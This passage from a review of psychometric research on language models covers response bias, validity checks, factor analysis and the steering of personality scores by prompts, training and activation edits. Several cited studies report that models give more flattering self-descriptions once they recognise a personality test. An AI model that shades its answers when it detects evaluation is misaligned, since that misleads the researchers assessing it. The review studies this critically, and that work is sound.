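People who agree that they worry about things tend to deny that they keep their cool, but models that gave higher ratings to the first kind of statement also gave higher ratings to the second. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models each gave the same rating to all 300 items. Excluding them lowers the correlations (middle column) and would reduce the bias share for models to roughly 78–87%.

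The researchers then added 24 risk-taking scales and tasks that 1,507 people had completed for an earlier study. Some are questionnaires and some are choices between gambles. Gambles can be reverse-keyed too, by moving the risky option from label "B" to label "A". This distinguishes a model that consistently chooses the risky option, and so switches labels, from one that simply favours "B".

Across all 29 instruments, the models' internal consistency, measured as the average correlation between items, fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95. The same correlation in people was −0.41. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, and their items correlated more strongly than people's did. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items dropped to about zero in the models but stayed well above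 zero in people. Some of the models' alphas on these instruments were negative, as low as −0.52 for one task.

The pattern held across ten ways of prompting, with the correlation staying between −0.83 and −0.95. The prompts varied whether earlier items stayed visible, how the researchers read off the answer and which end of the scale came first. The word "not" does not explain the pattern either, although models handle it unreliably and reversed items often contain it. When the researchers kept only reversed IPIP-NEO items without a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse averages changed by at most 0.08.

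Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Individual people's estimates contain noise, however, and proprietary models were consistently more biased than the average of everyone's estimates. That average is a very strict standard, because averaging reduces noise and also cancels individual biases that run in opposite directions.

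Scoring the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately shows how response bias affects a profile. A model with a bias of +0.5 on a five-point scale gets scores one point higher for neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness and the other traits when scored on the forward-keyed items than on the reverse-keyed ones. The two profiles nearly coincide for the average person but diverged for the models, more on risk than on personality. Meyer and colleagues count Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 among the models with substantial gaps. A researcher could make such a model look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

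### How far the result reaches

The bias share is a ratio that can be high either because models lean strongly toward one end of the scale or because they hardly differ in the trait. Developers train most chat models toward a similar helpful manner, so one would expect little trait variance in a panel of default assistants. A share of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of any one model's rating is bias.

It is also a share of the variance in the answers before scoring, and scoring a balanced questionnaire removes most of the bias. The IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale has 33 items keyed one way and 27 the other, so a model's score contains only a tenth of its bias, since (33 − 27)/60 = 0.1. Under the researchers' model, bias then makes up about 5% of the systematic variance in that score. On the BFI's openness scale, where eight of the ten items are forward-keyed, bias would make up about 70% if the variances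 were the same as on the IPIP-NEO. The paper's title therefore fits profiles from unbalanced scales better than profiles from the long IPIP-NEO, where the main problem is low trait variance.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are not properties of the models. This is true of the traits the profiles name, but the bias was stable within a model in both size and direction, especially within one questionnaire. A tendency to give high ratings is repeatable for a given model and answer format, and it could explain part of the high agreement between repeated measurements that other researchers have found when comparing models.

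All the models answered with their default personas and at temperature zero. The researchers think that sampling the answers would change little, given the size of the effects. But assigned personas can add large trait differences between respondents, which is one reason why studies of simulated personas report high alphas. The ten proprietary models are too few for separate statistical inference. The panel had no base models, so the data cannot show whether the bias comes from instruction tuning or was present before it. The measurement model also leaves out other response biases, such as a tendency to choose extreme ratings or the midpoint.

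### Leaning toward "yes" and leaning toward "no"

In an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of just over a million people. The models often agreed with both a statement of extraversion and an opposite statement of introversion.

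Agree bias is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after the reverse-keyed scores are flipped. Someone who agreed strongly with everything would have an agree bias of 4, and the human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. A score of 1.5 would be very unusual in a person. GPT-4's score was high but not exceptional, exceeding those of 89% of the human sample.

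This measure is the same quantity the newer study uses, on a different scale. In the notation above, it equals F − (6 − R), or F + R − 6, which is twice the estimated bias b. So b was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

Sühr and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences could cause the lean toward agreement, because the people who rate a model's replies may prefer replies that agree with them. Three models that all lean toward agreement fit that explanation, but the panel of 56 does not, because Meyer and colleagues found that some of its models lean toward agreement and others toward low ratings, whatever the statement says.

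The opposite of acquiescence, a tendency to answer negatively, also appears outside personality testing. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) rephrased classification questions about legal texts. For instance, instead of choosing between "Valid" and "Void", a model had to answer "yes" or "no" to "Is this clause valid?" In English, this change alone made all five tested models choose the negative answer more often, by 31% to 203%. Braun then asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the negative option in the neutral version, and he concludes that models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning. That comparison is doubtful because "no" now stands for the positive option, and all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the positive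 option in the neutral version. Judged by meaning, they moved toward the negative answer under both phrasings. In German and Polish, he found no consistent direction.

Braun tried only one phrasing per condition, and legal classification is very different from rating one's own sociability. But his first comparison shows that "acquiescence", psychologists' term for a tendency to agree, can be the wrong name for what a model does. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that newer models, including reasoning models, also vary, with some leaning strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". A correction that assumes every model leans toward "yes" would make some scores worse.

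### Social desirability

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Unlike response bias, it depends on what the item says. Most people would prefer to be agreeable, conscientious, sociable, open and calm. A respondent who wants to look calm gives low ratings to "I worry about things" and high ratings to "I keep my cool".

Suppose a respondent's honest neuroticism level is 3, and the wish to look good lowers the reported level by 1. The forward average is then 2 and the reverse average is 4. The formulas above return a trait level of 2 and a bias of 0, the same as for someone whose honest level is 2. Balanced keying therefore doesn't protect against this distortion. If all respondents distort their answers by the same amount, the distortion doesn't show in any correlation. If the amount varies between respondents, the differences count as trait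 variance and raise alpha.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, started a new session for each batch and varied the number of items per batch. GPT-4's scores became more socially desirable as the batches grew.

| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
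|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Increasing the number of items from one to ten shifted the scores of all eight tested models in the same direction, by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Rewording the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

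Salecha and colleagues think that the models pick up that they are taking a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 named the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 managed 55% and 45%. A larger batch might also have changed the scores simply because the model matched its later answers to its earlier ones. One experiment speaks against that as the whole explanation. When the researchers told GPT-4 that a single item came from a Big Five survey, its score moved about as much as in batches of five, with no earlier answers to match. Whether the model is managing an impression or continuing the text of a survey in the way such surveys usually go, the data cannot say. (Items whose wording gives away the trait cause a similar problem when researchers compare scores with behaviour.)

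Item keying also affected the size of the change, in a way that the trait-and-bias model doesn't fully capture. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed, but only 0.37 when every item was reverse-keyed, mostly by adding negations. If agreement were the only difference between the two versions, the ordinary questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have fallen between them. Its change was about 0.8, so the negated wording probably has an effect of its own.

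The reliability coefficients stayed high despite this. Salecha and colleagues report alphas above 0.8 for the separate scales and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the items are supposed to measure five different traits, and with 100 items an average inter-item correlation of 0.12 is enough to produce an alpha of 0.93.

Batch size also matters for interpreting the study of 56 models, in which Meyer and colleagues presented each item alone in the main analysis and found that the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. GPT-4's single-item scores in the older study were also near the midpoint, and moved away from it only when the model saw more of the test. Presenting items one at a time keeps a model's ratings from influencing each other, but it probably also produces the least flattering self-ratings, so the scores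 may differ from those on a full questionnaire given in one conversation.

### Which remedy repairs which fault

Balanced keying removes response bias from the total score, whatever the bias's direction, and lets a researcher estimate the bias separately. It needs well-matched items, because a reversed item is rarely the exact opposite of a forward one. Even in people, reversed items lower internal consistency somewhat. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative: keep the items but reverse the answer scale for half of them, so that a bias toward "5" means agreement in one half and disagreement in the other. They had not tested this, though reversing the scale for all items at once did not help in their experiments.

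Calibration tries to remove the bias directly. The researcher gives the model a question with no content, records the probability it assigns to each answer, and divides its probabilities on the real questions by these values. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes large gains in accuracy from this procedure in text classification. On a personality scale, it could remove a bias toward "yes" or "4". It would not remove social desirability bias, because a question without content has no socially desirable answer.

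Forced-choice items are meant to reduce socially desirable responding by having the respondent compare two statements about different traits. If both are equally flattering, a respondent who wants to look good has no reason to prefer either. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a test from 60 Big Five statements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. An optimisation program used the statement ratings to form 30 pairs, each with a difference in desirability of at most 0.18 points. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Worry about things" and "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas". The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale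 which statement fits better.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took the test as each of 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. Each persona responded to the same 60 statements as matched forced-choice pairs and as ordinary ratings, twice in each format, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Scores moved significantly in the flattering direction in all 45 comparisons (nine models by five traits) with ordinary ratings, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant with the forced-choice pairs.

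The experiment divided the average shift across personas by the shift's standard deviation, so a small change that was nearly the same for every persona would count as large. It also measured how far scores move when someone asks a model to fake, rather than how much flattery a model's ordinary answers contain, which is closer to what Salecha and colleagues tried to find out.

However, under honest instructions, the forced-choice scores generally matched the personas' intended levels less closely than ordinary ratings did. Most models still reached an average correlation of 0.50 or more. The weaker match may be partly because the forced-choice format produced 30 answers instead of 60.

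Scoring is also harder, because if each choice gives a point to one trait or the other, every respondent gets the same total and nobody can be high on everything. Such scores can be used to rank the traits within one respondent, but not to compare respondents. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model in which each answer depends on the difference between how well the two statements fit the respondent, and estimated the trait levels from those differences.

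That model cannot fully restore the information that the matching removes. In each of the 30 pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. A respondent who really is kinder, calmer and more diligent than another will find both statements in a pair more fitting, or both less fitting, and may make much the same choices. The pairs therefore hide real differences in overall goodness as well as faked ones. This matters little for telling whether a model has more of one trait than of another, but it could remove the difference a safety team is looking for when it wants to know whether one model is better behaved than the next.

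Forced choice also does not by itself remove a model's preference for the left-hand statement or the higher number. Such a preference will affect choices between paired statements as readily as ratings, as the gambles in the study of 56 models showed. Researchers can detect it by presenting each pair a second time with the statements swapped.

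## Agreement between questionnaires and separation of the five traits

Even after balanced keys and matched pairs remove known distortions from a score, it may not measure the intended trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Psychologists test whether it does, which they call construct validity, by checking whether the scores relate to other measurements as the trait should.

### Constructs and methods

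*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that is assumed to show in their test performance. No single outcome defines a construct such as cheerfulness, so showing that a test measures it requires several kinds of evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure is enough for predicting sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because academic ambition could produce the same correlation. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aims or values. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits all of these results.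 If an expected correlation is missing, the result is harder to interpret, because either test or the idea of the construct may be at fault.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a table. They argue that test scores depend on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the method influenced classmates' ratings far more than the trait did. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

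Separating the two influences takes at least two traits and two methods. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, colleagues | Agreeableness, colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
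| Extraversion, colleagues | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Agreeableness, colleagues | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.70) |

The two methods correlate at 0.50 for extraversion and 0.45 for agreeableness, which is evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske set three conditions for discriminant validity. First, these same-trait correlations should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.15 and 0.10. Second, they should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.30 and 0.35. This second condition is harder to meet because sharing a method raises correlations. Third, the pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever methods the researcher uses, although a meaningful comparison of patterns needs at least three traits.

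Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. They treat the two as regions on one continuum. If a second questionnaire replaced the colleagues in the table, the 0.50 might rise to 0.85, but the higher figure would be closer to a measure of reliability.

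### The validation study of 18 models

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to meet these standards with language models. They gave the IPIP-NEO and the BFI to six base models and twelve instruction-tuned ones, treating each of the 1,250 combinations of description and wording as a respondent. They considered a trait validly measured in a model only if its scores passed every check. Three reliability coefficients each had to reach 0.70. The correlation between the two questionnaires' scales for the same trait had to reach 0.60 and exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average.

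The table gives averages over the five traits for nine of the models. The gap is how much each model's same-trait correlations exceeded its different-trait correlations. The last column is the same-trait figure minus the gap, which shows how strongly scales for different traits correlated, ignoring sign.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
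| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

No base model showed any useful agreement between the questionnaires. Among the instruction-tuned models, agreement generally rose with size. Five of the 18 models reached the required gap of 0.40, though Mixtral barely did. The second check matters because questionnaires can agree with each other without separating the traits well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two questionnaires agreed strongly on each trait, but its scales for different traits also correlated at 0.56.

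The researchers then compared the IPIP-NEO scores with 11 related scales. In people, extraversion goes with positive emotion, neuroticism with negative emotion, agreeableness with low aggression, conscientiousness with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and openness with seeing oneself as creative. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with achievement, 0.73 with conformity and 0.59 with security. Larger instruction-tuned models did well on most of these comparisons, although size made little consistent difference for conscientiousness. In the base model PaLM 62B, openness correlated negatively with creativity.

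Several generations of models have followed the newest of the 18 tested, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the results improved with size and instruction tuning, current models would probably pass the same checks at least as easily. The more important uncertainty is what passing them shows.

### What the two questionnaires share

The IPIP-NEO and the BFI differ in length and come from different research traditions, but both ask for ratings of short self-descriptions on a five-point scale. Serapio-García and colleagues also gave the instructions and answer options parallel wording across the tests, so each respondent saw the same variations in both. The 0.90 correlation therefore lies well toward the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The 11 other scales are questionnaires too. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which they call common method bias, and note that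 nobody had validated the 11 scales for language models either. They also had models write social media posts to gather evidence that didn't come from questionnaires.

This objection weakens the 0.90 figure more than it weakens the gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations. A shared method tends to raise both kinds of correlation, so the difference between them can still show that the scores contain something specific to each trait. For the best models that difference was about 0.5, which would be hard to explain by a tendency to choose high numbers alone.

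For each respondent, the prompts for both questionnaires also began with the same description, so the agreement may show only that the model kept following that description. The base models received the same descriptions without producing similar agreement, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because their scores were too unreliable to correlate much with anything. In PaLM 62B, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

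The 1,250 respondents also came from only 50 descriptions, each used 25 times, so the correlations are less precise than they would be with 1,250 independent respondents. The main result holds even if each description counts as one respondent, in which case the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.83 to 0.94.

### Predicting one scale from another

The 11 additional scales are limited evidence that a model has the trait, because the model could also reproduce the human pattern by learning from its training text which human characteristics go together. For example, if a description suggests a shy person, the model can infer low extraversion and, from general knowledge, less positive emotion.

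Two studies with answers from real people show that models can do this. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models such as GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash the answers of 816 people in China to 20 Big Five items. The models used each person's answers to predict how that person would answer nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The researchers then compared the correlations among the scales in the predicted and human data. For Gemini, the human correlations accounted for 92% of the variation in the predicted ones. A baseline that used only the similarity in meaning between items did much worse.

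Gemini's correlations were also too strong. The slope of its correlations on the human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 corresponded to about 0.43 in Gemini. Every model the group tested had a slope above 1. Liu and colleagues think that models leave out the random error that weakens correlations between questionnaires when people answer them.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested that explanation with 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, including a ten-item Big Five test and scales of empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. Each model was given a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the answers to the other six, one item at a time. This was repeated for each questionnaire. The smallest instruction-tuned models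 produced correlations about half as strong as the human ones. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.53. After the human correlations were corrected for measurement error, the models with 7 billion parameters or more still had slopes between 1.19 and 1.39. Missing random error therefore explains only part of the exaggeration.

Some exaggeration would occur even if the predictions were as good as possible. Suppose x is a score in the prompt and y is a score the model has to predict. In people they correlate at r. R is the correlation between y and the best linear prediction of y from everything in the prompt. That prediction correlates with x at

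r / R

If r is 0.30 and R is 0.60, the predicted score correlates with x at 0.50. A real student's loneliness depends on many things that the prompt doesn't mention, but the model's prediction can vary only with what the prompt contains. The same reasoning applies to simulated people built from a few sentences each. The model's answers for each person can depend only on those sentences and the wording around them, so scores on different scales will tend to be strongly correlated.

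This affects how to read the 11 comparisons with other scales, because Serapio-García and colleagues counted a result as successful when the correlation matched or exceeded the human one. An exaggerated copy of the human pattern therefore passes as easily as an accurate one. Cronbach and Meehl, however, wrote that intelligence tests should relate to age, but that an item correlating at 0.95 with age would be suspect.

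The newer experiments also suggest that models may be able to reproduce relations between traits without instruction tuning. In Hsu and colleagues' data, the base version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters had a slope of 1.28. It is newer than the base models in the validation study, and its prompt included a full set of questionnaire answers, which provide much more information than a short biography. Either difference could explain why it did better.

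Hsu and colleagues also tested whether subscales that correlate in people have similar directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations with a person's answers on one subscale set to the maximum and then to the minimum, and used the difference as that subscale's direction. The similarities between directions correlated with the human correlations at 0.66 in the largest instruction-tuned model, but at 0.14 or lower in all seven base models, even though some base models reproduced the human correlations in their answers.

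In an earlier ICML abstract, Hsu and colleagues took the results to suggest that models "encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs". In their more cautious November 2026 version, they write that the experiments do not show that these directions produce the answers. Even if the experiments did show this, they would show how a model represents the correlations between human traits, and a model could represent human neuroticism very well without being neurotic in any sense.

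### Validity of an emulated personality

Serapio-García and colleagues mostly claim less than the phrase "personality traits in large language models" suggests. They call the traits "synthetic" throughout, and describe their results as evidence of how well models emulate human traits. The abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, limits the finding to some models "under specific prompting configurations". Serapio-García also speaks of models changing "how they mimic personality" in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge. The preprint is worded less carefully in places. For example, it proposes personality as a framework for quantifying latent traits that might predict models' behaviour in many tasks.

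The evidence is good for the claim about emulation. A model playing a character should keep the same character from one questionnaire to the next, and knowing how human traits go together is part of that skill. The shared description is not a design flaw for this claim, because the researchers wanted to measure whether the model follows it. For a claim about the model's own traits, the description and the model's knowledge of human traits are rival explanations that the experiment cannot rule out.

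### Factor analysis with simulated people

A questionnaire can also fail if its items don't form the five groups that its scoring assumes. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which gives each item a loading on each factor, roughly the correlation between the item and the factor. If the items group as assumed, the extraversion items load strongly on one factor and weakly on the other four, and reverse-keyed items load in the opposite direction.

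Sühr and colleagues ran such analyses on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the 2023 study that also measured agree bias. Each model answered the BFI-2 as 100 personas, either with its earlier answers in view or with each item in a new conversation. No model produced five clean groups of items in either condition. GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, more than the other two models did.

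The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst fixes the expected grouping in advance and calculates how well it reproduces the data. The CFI is a common index of fit, with a usual minimum of 0.95. The table shows results with earlier answers in view. The middle columns treat each trait separately, first as one factor and then as three narrower ones, which for extraversion are sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

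| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha but the worst fit for all five traits together, so its high alpha did not show that the items had the expected structure. The human figures also fall short of 0.95, so missing the threshold does not by itself distinguish models from people. The human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's personas fit about as well as people do. With the three narrower factors, the fit improves for people and gets worse for GPT-4. When the BFI-2's designers added a further factor for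 the tendency to agree, the fit for people became acceptable or nearly so. Sühr and colleagues could not get that analysis to reach a solution for any of the models.

They conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. A test is measurement invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer, regardless of their group. Without this property, a score of 4 can mean different things for a model and a person. The sample of 100 personas was small for an analysis of 60 items, which may have worsened the fit. The small sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the three models had the same number of personas but very different results.

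Serapio-García and colleagues thought factor analysis unsuitable for their data because they were not building a new test, and because repeating 50 descriptions does not create the random differences between individuals that the method needs. They ran it anyway as an exploration. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected factor, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Counting items is more lenient than a confirmatory test. Still, the results suggest that the better a model is at playing characters, the closer the factor structure of its simulated people comes to the human one, without fully matching it.

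### Repeated runs of one model

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, did not give the models personas. They compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, varying the temperature from run to run. They used the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, most of them close to the Big Five, and a questionnaire that measures dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

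GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers could not analyse its data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the answers about dark traits had too little common structure for a factor analysis. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave correlations between factors above 1, which are impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 found no solution. The human data fitted the expected six factors only moderately, but a follow-up analysis gave a plausible grouping.

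Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models, but their design can't establish that. Factor analysis looks for patterns in the differences between respondents, and here the respondents were runs of one model that differed only in temperature and random sampling. Giving one person a questionnaire four hundred times in an afternoon would probably also fail to reveal the traits, even though that person has a personality. The researchers treated each model as a population, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether this is right. Their results do show that comparing a model's average psychopathy score with the human average is unsafe without examining the structure of the answers.

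### Different models as respondents

Comparing how agreeable different models are requires data in which each model is a respondent. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) collected such data from 244 models in 49 families for *Personality Without Persons?*. They first examined whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires make sense as descriptions of a language model. The original items did not meet a sufficient standard, but items rewritten for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models.

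Differences between models accounted for 3% of the variation in scores. Averaging many scores per model could reveal these differences, but a single score from one model would be almost useless for detecting them.

The second problem, which more data would not solve, is that four of the five traits correlated with each other at 0.92 or higher. A model that scored high on one of the four nearly always scored high on the other three, so the separate names add almost no information. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar case among human tests. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence and found that its parts correlated no more strongly with each other than with parts of a test of general mental ability. Psychologists came to regard this as the classic example of a test that fails because it correlates too highly with something it should differ from.

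Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning moved scores toward socially desirable traits. This could help explain the merging, because if tuning pushes some models further than others toward describing themselves as friendly, diligent and open, those traits will rise and fall together across models. In people these traits can vary separately, since a diligent person may be unfriendly.

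### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues found a similar concentration well beyond the Big Five. They calculated a summary score for each of their 50 models on each of 45 questionnaires, which covered subjects from values to well-being. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the dimension that captures the most variation, then the one that captures most of what remains, and so on. The first dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The absolute correlation with the first dimension was above 0.50 for 32 of the 45 questionnaires, and was 0.93 for the HEXACO.

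Models from the same developer sometimes scored far apart on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3, the lowest of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5. Command R7B, a small model, had the highest score at 8.1.

To find out what the dimension reflects, three psychology interns rated 300 items, of which 289 were usable, without seeing the models' answers. They rated six properties, including how far an item attributes an inner life to the respondent and how desirable it would be to agree with it. Models high on the dimension tended to give higher ratings to items about inner life and lower ratings to desirable ones. The link with desirability was stronger (standardised coefficient −0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life). Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension. They stress that it concerns what models agree to about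 themselves and does not establish that any model has the experiences the items describe.

A second experiment supports the link with inner life. The researchers asked the same models to answer as a typical human being, which removes the question of whether an AI should claim to have feelings. The models disagreed less on some items under this instruction, and items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those where disagreement fell most. The researchers then used the items with reduced disagreement to score each model's original answers, and this score correlated at 0.86 with the first dimension.

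This interpretation is partial, because the six properties together explain only 22% of the variation in how strongly items relate to the dimension. A tendency to choose high or low numbers, which Meyer and colleagues found in most of their 56 models, would also affect all 45 questionnaires and may account for some of the rest. It can't account for everything, because models high on the dimension gave lower ratings to some items, including ones about loneliness and impulsivity. Whatever the mix of causes, two models with very different HEXACO profiles may differ mainly in how willing they are to describe themselves as having feelings and faults.

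## Steering scores to opposite poles

Telling models to answer as a typical human was enough to change their ratings of some items. Steerability is the degree to which someone can move scores or behaviour in a chosen direction with prompts, training or changes to a model's internal activations. Questionnaire scores have proved very steerable, and some researchers treat this as evidence that the scores measure personality.

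### Three ways to move a score

The easiest way to steer a score toward one pole is to prompt the model with adjectives that mark that end of the trait. For low conscientiousness, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses a description that begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". Replacing "extremely" with "a bit" makes the request milder, and the opposite adjectives request high conscientiousness. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) instead gives the desired level in the prompt as a number, such as 70 out of 100, with an explanation of the trait.

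Developers can further train a model on dialogues that express the level of a trait they want. This changes the model's weights, so the new tendency appears without any description in the prompt. Ordinary instruction tuning also changes the scores, even though that isn't its purpose. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions scored higher in openness and agreeableness and lower in neuroticism on the BFI.

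A researcher with access to a model's internals can also change its activations while it runs. At each layer the activations form a long list of numbers, h. A direction r is a fixed list of the same length, and steering adds a multiple of it:

h → h + αr

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets which way it goes.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for such directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, with a short explanation of every answer. They then put those explanations into prompts, asked the model ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, a linear regression found the weights w that best predicted the characters' scores s from their average activations a:

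s = w·a + b + ε

The weights then served as the direction r for that trait.

To test the direction for extraversion, Frising and Balcells showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As α moved from one extreme to the other, the model's choices switched from one kind of statement to the other in a few jumps. When α was above 0.4 or below −0.4, the model wrote gibberish. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose the extraverted statements at every value of α. In open-ended tasks, such as answering a dissatisfied customer, they saw little change, although they judged this by reading the replies and had no numerical measure. They consider training resource-intensive but more reliable than activation steering, and prompts flexible but brittle.

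### Nine levels of each trait

Serapio-García and colleagues tested how finely prompts could control scores. They started with Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and a psychometrician added others to fill gaps in its coverage of the IPIP-NEO's traits and facets, for a total of 104. Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "very" produced nine levels of each trait. The researchers combined these levels with the 50 personal descriptions from the validation study to make 2,250 profiles. Each of the twelve instruction-tuned models answered all 300 items under each profile.

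The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the requested level of a trait and the model's score. The correlation is 1 if a higher requested level always brings a higher score. Averaged over the five traits, it was at least 0.80 in eleven of the twelve models.

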